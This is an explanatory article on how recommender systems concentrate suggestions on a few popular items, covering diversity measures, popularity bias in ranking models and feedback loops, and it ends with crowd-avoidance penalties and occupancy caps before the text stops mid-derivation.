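# Recommender systems that send everyone to the same few items, and whether modelling competition for items restores diversity

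## Recommender systems and the assumption of unlimited supply

A recommender system is software that uses records of people's past choices to predict what else each person might like, then shows them a short list of suggestions. An item is anything the system can suggest, such as a film, a restaurant, a job vacancy or a school programme. Online shops, streaming services, social networks, dating sites and job boards run such systems, and many of their customers follow the suggestions. In *Recommender Systems*, Lü, Medo and colleagues (2012) cite a Netflix engineer's 2009 figure that customers picked 60% of the DVDs they rented by post from personalised recommendations.

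Most recommenders work out each person's list separately, yet the lists tend to feature the same few popular items. This makes film recommendations monotonous, and it can defeat the purpose of restaurant or job recommendations, because people sent to the same place get in each other's way. One remedy is to model the competition directly, by lowering an item's value as the system recommends it to more people, or by capping how many people it is recommended to. Spreading people out like this is usually thought to make recommendations worse, because it moves people away from the items that suit them best. Evidence from film data and, more recently, from job and school markets has helped to show whether it does.

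### From past choices to a list

The raw material is a table of who chose what. Some tables hold ratings, commonly one to five stars; others record only that a user bought, watched or clicked on something. Lü and colleagues give a miniature with three users and three films:

| User | *Titanic* | *Casablanca* | *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Carol | 5 | ? | 2 |

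Carol has not rated *Casablanca*, and the task is to predict her rating. Her ratings of the other two films are similar to Alice's and opposite to Bob's. Collaborative filtering, a standard method named for pooling many users' opinions, uses this pattern to make the prediction. It starts from Carol's average rating, 3.5, and adds a weighted average of how far the other users rated *Casablanca* above or below their own averages. Each user's weight is the correlation between their past ratings and Carol's, which on the two shared films is +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. Alice rated *Casablanca* 0.67 above her average. Bob rated it 0.67 below his, which also raises the prediction because his weight is negative. The predicted rating is 3.5 + 0.67, or about 4.2 stars. Two shared films are far too few for a reliable prediction, but a real system does the same arithmetic with thousands of users and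 keeps only those whose tastes are closest to Carol's.

The 4.2 is a score that estimates how much a given user will like or use a given item. All recommenders compute a similar score for each pair of user and item, but what it measures varies. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026), a study with the French public employment service, describes some job recommenders that predict clicks, others that predict applications or actual hires, and others that measure how well a vacancy fits what the job seeker asked for. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the social network X uses an AI model that scores posts entirely from the user's past interactions, to get more likes and fewer blocks. The posts it scores come both from accounts the user follows and from the wider platform, according to the trade outlet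 PPC Land.

Once the system has scored the items, it drops those the user already has, sorts the rest by score and shows the top few.

### Testing on held-out data

Only users can say whether a list of recommendations was good, and asking them is slow and expensive, so researchers test systems on choices that users have already made. They hide some of these choices, usually a random 10%, let the system work from the rest, and count how many of the hidden choices, called held-out data, appear in its lists. The best-known test of this kind was a public contest that Netflix launched in October 2006. The company released about 100 million film ratings, withheld another 2.8 million, and offered $1,000,000 to any team that could predict the withheld ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. A team won the prize in September 2009.

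Netflix judged entrants by the average size of their errors in stars, and that measure has an odd weakness. Lü and colleagues found that on Netflix data one can get a respectable error simply by predicting, for every film, the user's own average rating. Such a predictor has no ability to recommend anything, since it gives all films the same score. Tests of lists therefore more often use precision, the share of recommended items that turn out to be among the user's held-out choices:

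precision = (recommended items found in the user's held-out data) ÷ (items recommended)

Researchers average precision over all users, and the values are low partly because each user has few hidden items to find. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2015), in *Network-based recommendation algorithms*, compared 19 methods on data from 943 users and 1,682 films, with lists of 50 films each. The most precise method reached 0.090, or four and a half hits per list. But the average user had chosen only 88 films, so a 10% sample hides about nine of them, and even a perfect list of 50 could score no more than about 0.18 for such a user. Precision is therefore useful for comparing methods on the same data, but a single value is hard to interpret on its own.

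The test counts a recommended film as a miss if the user would have loved it but never came across it. Gualdi, Medo and Zhang (2013), in *Crowd Avoidance and Diversity in Socio-Economic Systems and Recommendation*, point out that the test also favours methods that recommend popular items, because a random draw from past choices contains many of them. If a method has an adjustable setting, trying many values and reporting the one that does best on the held-out data overstates the method's performance. Yu and colleagues therefore hide a second 10% of the choices, use it to pick the setting, and then measure performance on the rest of the hidden data.

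Precision also counts a hit the same whether the system recommended the item to one user or to all of them, a property that usually goes unmentioned.

### What the system leaves out

A recommender system usually scores every item for each user and recommends the items with the highest scores, regardless of what it recommends to other users. The assumption that justifies this is unlimited supply, meaning that an item is worth the same to a user however many other users the system sends to it.

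The procedure relies heavily on other people's past choices, as it did on Alice's and Bob's in the guess about Carol, but it ignores what the system is currently recommending to other people. The score often depends on an item's popularity, which is the number of users who chose it in the past data, but never on its occupancy, which is the number of users to whom the system is currently recommending it.

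Assuming unlimited supply makes the computation much easier, because a problem with a million users splits into a million small problems that a computer can solve in any order or all at once. Bied and colleagues make this assumption in their model, where vacancies are "ranked independently for each job seeker". They acknowledge that many people may therefore receive the same vacancy, which can change each person's real chance of being hired. Accounting for this, they write, would require solving a single assignment problem for everybody, with limits on how often the system may recommend each vacancy.

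The assumption of unlimited supply comes from the field's origins. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, observe that researchers designed most recommendation methods for settings such as content streaming, where capacity is not a constraint. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, give the same account but note a growing body of work on scarcity. Researchers were slow to notice this work. Christakopoulou, Kawale and Banerjee (2017), in *Recommendation under Capacity Constraints*, studied items with limited seats or stock and wrote that they knew of no recommender method designed to respect such limits, although Gualdi and colleagues had published one in a physics journal four years earlier.

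### Where supply is unlimited, and where it is not

The assumption of unlimited supply is practically exact for a streamed film, because the ten-thousandth viewer sees the same film as the first. The same is true of songs, e-books and social network posts. Besbes and colleagues put Netflix, Spotify and YouTube in this class, and add Amazon and Alibaba as long as stock is plentiful. The assumption is roughly true for a shop with 5,000 kettles in its warehouse, which can ignore crowding until orders approach 5,000. Supply was slightly more limited for DVD rental by post. Gualdi and colleagues did not expect overcrowding to matter much there, but they mention that a limited number of physical copies could leave customers waiting for a popular title.

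The assumption of unlimited supply is false for restaurant tables. *Interactive Recommendations for Optimal Allocations in Markets with Constraints* (2022) describes a naive recommender that sends many users to a very popular restaurant, which they then find overcrowded. The paper's other examples are library books with few copies, university courses with a fixed number of seats, and roads. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) raises the same concern about tourist sights. The general term for this problem is congestion, the loss users suffer when a recommender sends more of them to an item than the item can serve.

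The problem is worse for job vacancies, because a typical vacancy takes one person. If fifty people apply, each spends effort on an application and forty-nine fail. The chance of success may also be part of the recommender's score. If the system estimates that chance from past hiring and then sends fifty similar people to the same employer, the competition it creates makes the estimate less accurate.

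School admissions have the same structure on a larger scale. In New York City, pupils leaving middle school rank their choices from more than 900 high school programmes, each with limited places, and a central procedure assigns each pupil to one. The city already shows applicants an estimate of their chances at each programme, where "High" means at least 99%. Chiang and colleagues warn that if advice steers enough applicants to one programme, even those with a "High" estimate may be rejected, because the estimate did not account for the extra competition the advice created.

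Congestion can also build up over time, so that one customer's choice affects those who arrive later. *Dynamic Service Recommendation with Congestion-Dependent Joining* (2026) considers a platform with two services, one valuable but slow, the other less valuable but never busy. Customers arrive one at a time and are less willing to join a long queue. A policy that always makes the best immediate recommendation keeps recommending the slow service even when it has a queue, because customers who do join bring in more revenue. But each one who joins makes later customers less likely to join. A better policy sends customers to the other service while the queue drains. In the worst cases, the short-sighted policy earns little more than half of the best possible revenue.

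Crowding can hurt even when an item has no limit on seats or stock. Both Gualdi and colleagues and Lü and colleagues discuss using data on what countries already produce to recommend new industries to them. Any number of countries may take up the same product, but if they all do, they compete with one another and earn less from it. Lü and colleagues therefore describe a range, from e-books, where crowding hardly exists, to items that no two customers can share. They expect the most difficulty with items in the middle, where a few extra customers do no harm but many do.

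### Ten diners and three restaurants

For example, ten people with the same tastes want dinner, and there are three restaurants, A, B and C. The system scores A at 10, B at 7 and C at 4 for each diner. It recommends A to the first diner because A has the highest score. That recommendation doesn't change the scores for the next diner, so the system recommends A to the other nine as well, and all ten go there.

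If A, B and C were films, this would be the right answer. The ten scores add up to 100, and every other allocation gives a lower total. Moving one diner to B lowers it to 97, and moving one to C lowers it to 94. Under unlimited supply, spreading the diners out always lowers the total score. The belief that diversity requires giving up accuracy rests largely on this arithmetic.

The total of 100 depends on two assumptions. The first is that a dinner at A is worth 10 whether the restaurant is otherwise empty or has nine other customers. If the kitchen can handle only a few of them, the real total is lower, and some diners would be better off at B. A system that divides each restaurant's score by some function of its occupancy can account for this, and will split the diners between the two restaurants. The second assumption is that the scores are correct. If the system has overrated A for some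 diners, they may be happier elsewhere even when A has room for everyone.

The example is extreme because the diners have identical tastes. If ten diners each preferred a different restaurant, the same procedure would recommend ten different restaurants and no crowd would form. Concentration arises when a system gives the same items the highest scores for many users, which often happens because systems learn from data in which a few items are already popular. Assuming unlimited supply then leaves nothing to limit that concentration.

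### Two kinds of diversity

"Diversity" has two meanings in this literature, and a system can do well on one while failing on the other. Individual diversity is how much the items in one user's list differ from each other. Aggregate diversity is how widely the recommendations to all users are spread over items.

Suppose that an online bookshop recommends the same five best-sellers, each from a different genre, to every customer. Each customer's list is varied, but the shop is promoting only five titles from a catalogue of perhaps a million. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation*, use a similar example to show that aggregate diversity is not just an average of individual diversity. Their opposite case is a system that gives each user items from a single category, but a different category for each user. In a bookshop, one customer might see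 five books on chess and the next five on Portuguese cooking. Each list would have little variety, but the shop would recommend many different books across all its customers.

To measure individual diversity, researchers average the similarity of every pair of items in a user's list. Yu and colleagues count two films as similar if largely the same people have chosen them. A low average means a varied list. The calculation doesn't compare one user's list with another's, so making each list more varied may not reduce the crowd at restaurant A.

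Wu and colleagues link individual diversity to customer satisfaction and aggregate diversity to fairness among providers (the sellers, musicians or authors who want a share of the attention). That division works when supply is unlimited, but when items are scarce, customers also have a direct interest in aggregate diversity, because without it they have to queue. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, a review of 144 studies, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) make this connection by treating congestion in cities as an extreme case of concentration.

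### Counting how many items a system really recommends

The crudest measure of aggregate diversity is coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one list. It has an obvious defect: an item that the system recommends once counts for as much as an item that it recommends to everybody. Gualdi and colleagues use the effective number of items instead. Let *n* be the number of users to whom the system recommends a given item, and let *N* be the total number of recommendations it makes, which is the number of users times the length of each list. Then

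effective number of items = *N*² ÷ (sum of *n*² over all items)

Suppose 100 users each get one recommendation, and 70 get the first item, 20 the second and 10 the third. The total squared is 10,000, and the squared counts (4,900, 400 and 100) add up to 5,400. Dividing 10,000 by 5,400 gives about 1.85, so although the system recommends three items, the recommendations are as concentrated as if it had shared them equally among slightly fewer than two. With a split of 98, 1 and 1, the figure falls to 1.04, although coverage is the same in both cases.

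If one picks two recommendations at random, putting the first back before drawing the second, the chance that both are for the same item is 1 divided by the effective number. The effective number equals the size of the catalogue when the system recommends every item equally often, and it is 1 when all users get the same single item, as the ten diners did. The minimum is higher for longer lists because a list cannot repeat an item. If everyone gets the same five books, for example, the effective number is 5.

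One of two other common measures is the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to describe income inequality and which works equally well for inequality of recommendations. It is 0 when all items are recommended equally often and approaches 1 when a single item out of many gets every recommendation, so a high value means low diversity. For the 70/20/10 split it is 0.40. Unlike the effective number, the Gini coefficient depends on items that are never recommended. Adding a fourth item that the system never recommends raises the Gini coefficient to 0.55 but leaves the effective number at 1.85. Comparing Gini coefficients between a small catalogue and a large one therefore requires some care.

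The remaining measure is the share of one user's list that does not appear in another's, averaged over all pairs of users. It is 0 if all lists are identical and 1 if no two users share an item. With lists of equal length and many users, this average difference also reflects how concentrated the recommendations are, because it is very nearly 1 minus the list length divided by the effective number. Yu and colleagues report an average difference of 0.425 for a simple method on Netflix data with 10,000 users, 6,000 films and lists of 50. This means that two users had, on average, about 29 of their 50 films in common, and that the effective number was about 87 films out of the 6,000.

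None of these metrics measures whether people want the items recommended to them. A system that recommended items at random would score close to the best possible value on all of them, but its precision would be very low.

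## Why recommendations concentrate on a few popular items

Most scoring methods favour items that many people chose in the past, so the same items rank highest for many users. This concentrates recommendations on those items, which the assumption of unlimited supply permits. Researchers call it popularity bias when methods favour popular items more than users' preferences warrant. Part of this bias arises when a method turns a single set of past choices into scores. More can build up over time, because people follow the recommendations and their choices become the data for the next round.

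### How a random walk favours popular items

Probabilistic spreading (ProbS) is a scoring method simple enough to work through by hand. It needs only a record of who chose what, without ratings. Yu and colleagues describe it as a two-step random walk. To score items for one user, the method places one unit of "resource" on each item the user has chosen. It splits each item's unit equally among all the users who chose that item, then splits each user's total equally among all the items that user chose. An item's score is the total amount it receives in the second step.

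Take six users and three films:

| User | Western | Hit | Cult film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | ✓ | | |
| Emil | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Finn | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Gina | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Hugo | | ✓ | |
| Iris | | ✓ | |

Dora has seen only the western, so her one unit starts there. It splits equally among the western's four viewers, Dora, Emil, Finn and Gina. Dora's quarter returns to the western. Emil and Finn each pass an eighth to the hit, Gina passes an eighth to the cult film, and all three return their other eighth to the western. The hit scores 0.25 and the cult film 0.125, so the system recommends the hit to Dora.

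ProbS adds up the resource that arrives from each user and does not divide by the size of an item's audience, so an item with more users has more routes by which resource can reach it. This gives the hit an advantage over the cult film, even though the cult film is arguably the better match. Everyone who chose the cult film also chose the western, compared with only half of those who chose the hit.

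The formula makes the imbalance exact. The share of a unit on item B that ends up on item A is

*W*(B to A) = (1 ÷ *k* of B) × (sum of 1 ÷ *number of items chosen*, over users who chose both)

where *k* is popularity. The sum is the same in both directions, so the two shares differ only through the popularity of the starting item. The western has four users and the cult film has one. A unit on the cult film sends one half to the western, but a unit on the western sends only one eighth to the cult film, a ratio of four to one. Fans of obscure films are thus likely to get popular films recommended to them, and much less happens in the other direction.

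A similar calculation gives the total for each item. Suppose that the method runs for all six users at once. Each item starts with one unit for every user who chose it, so it sends one unit to each of them. Each user then holds as many units as they have items, and returns one to each item. An item therefore finishes with exactly as many units as it has users. In other words, the scores that an item receives from ProbS, added up over all users, equal its popularity. (Some of that total belongs to users who already have the item, and the system discards it.)

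The system then sorts the scores and recommends only the top few items, which makes recommendations more concentrated than the past choices. If it recommended items in proportion to their scores, the two would be roughly equally concentrated. Dora's scores favour the hit by two to one, but if her list has one place, she is shown only the hit. A thousand users with Dora's history would all be shown the hit instead of the cult film. Sorting has this effect with any method whose scores favour popular items, even moderately.

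### The strongest pattern in the scores

Many current systems instead represent each user and each item by a vector, a short list of numbers. They compute a score by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores are high for items that users chose. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, found that popularity becomes the strongest pattern in the scores, even though it is not an explicit part of this procedure.

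They trained several such models, wrote out the full table of scores for every user and item, and split it into layers by a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

score of item *i* for user *u* = *σ*₁ *p*₁(*u*) *q*₁(*i*) + *σ*₂ *p*₂(*u*) *q*₂(*i*) + …

Each layer has a set of item values, *q*, a weight for each user, *p*, and an overall strength, *σ*. The layers run from strongest to weakest. Within a single layer, all users with a positive weight rank the items in the same order, so differences in their tastes appear only when several layers are added together.

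The first layer is the best approximation to the whole table that a single layer can give. If only one ranking of the items could be used to guess what everybody chose, the ranking by popularity would be hard to beat, and the first layer is very close to it. Lin and colleagues compared the item values *q*₁ with the items' popularity by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was above 0.98 for three models, each trained in three ways on data about films, reviews and news. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the largest numbers in each list, so this result shows a close match for popular items but is weak evidence of how the layer orders obscure ones.

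The match follows from some short algebra. A well-trained model reproduces the strongest layers of the original table of choices, so one can work with that table directly. Popularity is the sum of each column in it, and adding up the layers column by column gives

popularity = *σ*₁ *P*₁ *q*₁ + *σ*₂ *P*₂ *q*₂ + …

where *P* is the sum of all users' weights in a layer. In the first layer no user has a negative weight, so the weights add up to a large number, and *σ*₁ is also the largest strength. The later layers separate users with one taste from users with another, which takes both positive and negative weights, and these tend to cancel. If they cancel almost completely, only the first term is left and popularity is nearly proportional to *q*₁.

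How far they cancel depends on the data. Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cosine when popularity follows a steep power law, with an item's popularity inversely proportional to its rank raised to some power greater than 2. But under such a law the top item would have more than 60% of all interactions. In one of their own datasets, from the review site Douban, the top item has less than 1%, so the measured cosines are much better evidence than the theorem.

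Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, drops the power law, which he notes often fits real popularity data poorly, and proves limits for any distribution. One of them uses *μ*, the sum of the squared popularities divided by the number of users. If *μ* is greater than *σ*₂², then

cosine² ≥ (*σ*₁² ÷ *μ*) × (*μ* − *σ*₂²) ÷ (*σ*₁² − *σ*₂²)

and otherwise there is no guarantee at all. Suppose that *σ*₁² is 100 and *σ*₂² is 20. If *μ* is 80, the cosine must be at least 0.97, but if *μ* is 25 the guarantee falls to 0.5. Lyubinin also proves upper limits, so in some data popularity cannot match the first layer closely. He expects weaker matches where popularity tails off in other ways, for example along a log-normal curve.

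Popularity and the first layer can match poorly on a site with two language communities of almost equal size. If the communities have no films in common, the first layer may describe only the larger one, while popularity covers both, and the cosine is then only about 0.7. Recommendations on such a site can still be concentrated, because each community may get its own few hits, so a weak match doesn't imply that recommendations are diverse.

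### Why models exaggerate popularity

The models that Lin and colleagues tested favoured popular items even more heavily than their training data did. In the Douban dataset, which has 47,890 users and 26,047 items, the most popular 20% of items account for 86.3% of all interactions. After training, a standard vector model gave those items over 99.7% of the places in its recommendation lists, leaving less than 0.3% for the other 20,800 or so. The top 0.6%, roughly 160 items, filled more than 63% of the places.

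The layers help explain this. A model ranks a popular item above a less popular one for a user when the popular item's lead in the first layer is larger than what the other layers add in favour of the less popular one. Two common features of these models make this happen more often by weakening the other layers relative to the first.

One reason is that the vectors are short. A product of vectors with *d* numbers each has at most *d* layers. If *d* is 1, the single layer gives every user with a positive weight the same ranking. Longer vectors can capture more individual taste, but they use more memory and can make the model fit noise in its data, so designers keep them fairly short. When Lin and colleagues shortened the vectors on MovieLens film data, both the first layer's share of the total strength and the proportion of popular items in the lists rose.

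The other is the way that training proceeds. Models of this type learn by gradient descent, which improves the vectors in many small steps, and strong layers grow much faster than weak ones. Lin and colleagues borrow a formula for this from earlier work on neural networks, which holds exactly when the steps are infinitely small:

*σ*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*) ÷ (e^(2*st*) − 1 + *s* ÷ *σ*(0))

Here *t* is training time and *s* is the strength the layer would reach if training never stopped. Suppose one layer would eventually reach a strength of 10 and another a strength of 1, and both start at 0.01. When the strong layer is halfway to its final value, the weak one has reached only 2% of its own. If training stopped then, the model would have learned a lot about what is popular and almost nothing about the taste that the weak layer describes.

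Real training runs for longer than that. In the MovieLens experiment, popularity bias was most severe at the start and eased during training, but it was still pronounced at the end, when many of the weaker layers were far from their final strength. Designers could train for longer, but this takes more computing time and again risks fitting noise in the data.

### When recommendations become data

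When a system recommends a film to thousands of people, many of them watch it, and the system records those views. These views make the film more popular, which can raise its scores further the next time the system computes them.

Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, simulated this loop, starting from the real choices of about 1,000 MovieLens users and about 1,000 Netflix users. In each round, every user drops their oldest choice and makes a new one. With some probability they pick from a list of 20 recommendations, favouring those near the top, and otherwise they choose without the system's help. The system then computes new lists from the changed data, and this repeats until the distribution of popularity stabilises.

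Their recommender scores an item by its similarity to the items the user already has:

similarity of A and B = (users who chose both) ÷ (*k* of A × *k* of B)^*θ*

The setting *θ* decides how much an item's popularity counts against it. At 0 the formula just counts shared users, which favours popular items, and at 1 it favours obscure ones. When all users followed the recommendations, the Gini coefficient of popularity changed as follows:

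| Data | At the start | After feedback, *θ* = 0 | After feedback, *θ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Netflix | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Feedback can therefore increase or reduce concentration, depending on which items the scoring method favours. With methods that favour popular items, the recommender could concentrate choices more than if users had picked items at random with probability proportional to popularity. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the shortness of the recommendation list. A user picking at random in this way will sometimes choose an obscure film, but a user choosing from 20 recommendations can do so only if the list includes one.

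The concentration was also hard to reverse. Zeng and colleagues found that switching *θ* from 1 to 0 turned an even distribution of popularity into a fully concentrated one, but switching from 0 to 1 only partly reversed the concentration. A film that has lost all its users shares no users with any other film, so its similarity to every other film is zero and the system can never recommend it again. How far this applies to a real site depends on how much old data it deletes. The simulation deletes old choices to imitate systems that use recent data, but a site that kept its full history would still have some basis for recommending a neglected film.

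In the simulation, preventing concentration also meant accepting lower precision. Precision on held-out data was highest when *θ* was about 0.6. To keep the Gini coefficient from rising above its original value in the long run, Zeng and colleagues had to choose a higher *θ*, which lowered precision by 17% on MovieLens and 12% on Netflix. But they measured precision only on the original data, before any feedback, so the figures don't show which setting would recommend better after many rounds.

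Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar loop with newer methods in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. They used Amazon purchases by 2,191 people, sorted into 1,561 product categories, to simulate two years of shopping. At the end of each month they retrained the recommender on the most recent data, most of which its own recommendations had by then helped to create. They varied how often shoppers accepted a recommendation, from never to always.

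As shoppers accepted recommendations more often, each shopper spread their purchases more evenly over the categories they bought from. The Gini coefficient for individual shoppers fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the method. But with most methods, purchases by all shoppers together became more concentrated. LightGCN, which passes information along the network of users and items much as ProbS does, was the extreme case. When shoppers always accepted its recommendations, it recommended only the 20 most popular categories. Its lists had 20 places, so everyone got the same list and the effective number of items was the lowest possible. The average overlap between two shoppers' purchases rose by up to 110%.

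NeuMF, which uses a neural network to combine user and item vectors, was the most precise recommender in the comparison but not the most concentrated. Its precision for lists of ten was 0.140, against 0.094 for LightGCN and 0.078 for recommending the most popular categories. Its effect on the diversity of all purchases combined varied with how often shoppers accepted its recommendations. When they always did, their combined purchases were about as diverse as those of shoppers who never did, and they had less in common with one another. This is only one method in one simulation, and the simulated shoppers choose by a formula that ignores prices and brands.

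### Sales in a real shop

Individual shoppers can buy a wider range of items while total sales concentrate on fewer. Fleder and Hosanagar (2008) described this combination in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, using a mathematical model and simulations. They wanted to reconcile two popular beliefs, that recommenders help people discover new products and that they only reinforce best-sellers. They concluded that both can be true, because a recommender may lead each person to new products but lead similar people to the same ones.

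Suppose that four readers have different favourite authors, and each buys two books by their favourite. The eight sales are spread equally over four authors, so the effective number of authors is 4. A recommender then leads each reader to replace one of the two books with one by the same fifth author. Each reader now buys from two authors instead of one, but total sales are more concentrated. The fifth author has four sales and the others have one each, so the effective number falls to 64 ÷ 20, or 3.2.

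The model is also path-dependent, meaning early events affect where the market ends up. If two equally good novels come out together and one happens to sell a few more copies in the first week, a system that learns from sales is more likely to recommend that one, and its lead can grow.

A model can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Sales records are hard to interpret because a product that sells well after a shop starts recommending it might have sold well anyway. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. It covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Most visitors saw no recommendations. About a tenth saw products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed,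 and another tenth saw products that people who bought it had also bought.

Both panels increased sales per visitor by roughly 5%. Both also made total sales more concentrated than in the group without recommendations, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The panel based on purchases had the larger effect. Each customer's purchases became slightly more varied, if anything, but most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Total sales became more concentrated for the reason the model had predicted. An analysis of which products people bought together showed that customers explored new types of product, but similar customers explored the same ones.

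Obscure products sold more with recommendations than without, but popular products gained more, so the obscure ones lost market share. Whether recommendations harmed the makers of obscure products depends on whether harm is measured by sales or by market share.

Because the retailer assigned visitors at random, the experiment is the best evidence here that ordinary recommenders concentrate demand. It is weaker evidence about long-term feedback. The system updated its recommendations every three days, but two weeks is a short time for a feedback loop to develop, and four-fifths of the visitors never saw a panel. The experiment is also a weak test of individual variety, because most buyers bought only one item. It tested only two versions of one method, although Lee and Hosanagar report that this method was by far the most common among online shops at the time.

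### Are popular items simply better?

One objection is that many items are popular because they are good. If most people would enjoy a film, a system that recommends it to most people is working properly, and the result is not a bias.

Lin and colleagues weakened the first layer of their model by penalising its strength. As they increased the penalty, accuracy on held-out data first rose and then fell. Popularity therefore does contain useful information about what people will choose, but the original model relied on it too heavily. Tests on held-out data favour popular items, but two of the datasets include ratings that users gave to items shown to them at random, which removes that advantage. On those ratings, a weaker first layer also improved accuracy, by about 2% and 6%.

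People also differ in how much they like popular things. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should match each user's taste for popular or obscure items. To check this, they compare the popularity of a user's recommendations with that of the items in the user's history. If the two match, half of the items in the history should be less popular than the median recommendation. A larger fraction means the recommendations are too popular for that user, and a smaller one means they are too obscure.

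One study tested a widely used model that predicts a user's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. For visits to places in Tokyo, the recommendations matched users' taste for popular items well. For two sets of film ratings and one of beer reviews, the recommendations were on average slightly less popular than users' earlier choices: the median recommendation was more popular than only about 45% of the items in a user's history. The usual complaint that recommenders push popular items too hard was therefore wrong for these users. Methods that made everyone's recommendations less popular mostly worsened the match, while a correction that adjusted to each user improved it with little loss of accuracy.

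This is a good reason not to treat every popular recommendation as an error, but it leaves most of the concentration unexplained. A system can match everybody's taste for hits and still recommend the same few hits to all of them. Suppose a site has 500 equally popular films and 1,000 users who each want ten popular films. It could recommend the same ten to everyone or spread its recommendations evenly over all 500. Both would match the users' taste for popularity perfectly, but the effective number of items would be 10 in the first case and 500 in the second. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish the popularity of recommendations from their concentration, and they aim to correct only the mismatch with each user's history, not popularity or concentration itself.

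A user's history is also an imperfect record of taste. If an earlier recommender showed someone mostly hits, their history will contain mostly hits, and a new system that matches that history will recommend mostly hits too. The randomised experiment in the Canadian shop found that recommendations change what people buy, so earlier recommendations probably created some of the demand for popular items that these systems measure.

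The objection also relies on unlimited supply. A restaurant may deserve its high score from every diner but have too few tables for all of them.

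## Adding competition for items to the score

A system can account for crowding without changing how it computes scores. Gualdi and colleagues take the scores from any existing method and, before producing the final lists, lower an item's value as the system assigns more users to it. This step needs only the scores and a running count of the users assigned to each item. Lü, Medo, Zhang and colleagues had raised the idea a year earlier, calling it "crowd-avoidance".

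### A soft penalty or a hard cap

In the soft version, the value of an item to a user is

value = *u* ÷ *n*^*b*

where *u* is the user's score for the item, *n* is the item's occupancy, and *b* sets how much crowding matters. Dividing by *n*^*b* is the competition term. If *b* is 1, a restaurant with a score of 10 is worth 10 to a lone diner, 5 to each of two diners and 1 to each of ten. If *b* is 0.5 the penalty is milder, and the restaurant is still worth about 3.2 to each of ten.

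When *b* is 0, *n*^*b* is always 1 and the formula reduces to the case of unlimited supply. When *b* is very large, crowding outweighs almost any difference in score, so each user picks from the emptiest items and uses the scores only to choose among them. For values in between, a user accepts a busier item if its score is high enough to make up for the crowd.

The hard version is an occupancy cap, *m*. An item keeps its full score for up to *m* users and is worth nothing beyond that:

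value = *u* if *n* ≤ *m*, and 0 if *n* > *m*

A cap *m* as large as the number of users has no effect, and a cap of 1 limits each item to one user. For every user to have a place, *m* times the number of items must be at least the number of users.

Gualdi and colleagues compare the extremes with two kinds of particle. Fermions, such as electrons, cannot share a state, which corresponds to a cap of 1 or a very large *b*. Any number of bosons, such as photons, can share a state, which corresponds to *b* = 0. A restaurant with forty seats falls between these extremes, where there is no matching particle. A cap of 1 and a very large *b* also give different results when users outnumber items. With ten diners and three restaurants, a very large *b* spreads the diners evenly, while a cap of 1 leaves seven of them without a restaurant.

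The cap can vary between items. Gualdi and colleagues suggest

*m* = *C* × *k*^*l*

where *k* is the item's popularity, *l* sets how strongly the cap depends on it, and *C* fixes the average cap. If *l* is 0, all items have the same cap. If *l* is 0.5, an item with 100 times as many past users gets a cap ten times as high. This lets a system limit crowds while still allowing popular items more users than obscure ones.

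### The ten diners again

The ten diners from earlier all score restaurant A at 10, B at 7 and C at 4. Suppose that they arrive one at a time, and that each counts themselves in *n* when comparing restaurants. With *b* = 1, a restaurant's value depends on how many diners it has, including the new arrival:

| Diners, including the new arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
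| 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The first diner goes to A. The second would get 5 there but 7 at B, so goes to B. The third goes to A for 5, and the fourth prefers to get 4 at C, which is empty, than to be the third diner at A. Each new diner takes the highest value still available, and the ten highest values in the table are five from A, three from B and two from C.

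The same procedure gives these results for other settings:

| Setting | Diners at A, B and C | Effective number of items | Total of the original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 1 | 100 |
| *b* = 0.5 | 6, 3, 1 | 2.2 | 85 |
| *b* = 1 | 5, 3, 2 | 2.6 | 79 |
| Very large *b* | 4, 3, 3 | 2.9 | 73 |
| Cap of 4 | 4, 4, 2 | 2.8 | 76 |

The last column shows the apparent loss from diversity, which is real only if crowding does no harm and the scores are correct. If each diner's enjoyment falls with the square root of the number of diners at the same restaurant, as *b* = 0.5 assumes, sending all ten diners to A gives a total value of 31.6, while the 6/3/1 split gives 40.6.

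With many users, the procedure leads to a simple rule. Suppose that all users have the same tastes and that one item currently offers more than the others. New users choose it until its value has fallen to the level of the rest. After a large crowd has arrived, all the items therefore offer nearly the same value, *v*:

*u* ÷ *n*^*b* = *v*, so *n* = (*u* ÷ *v*)^(1/*b*)

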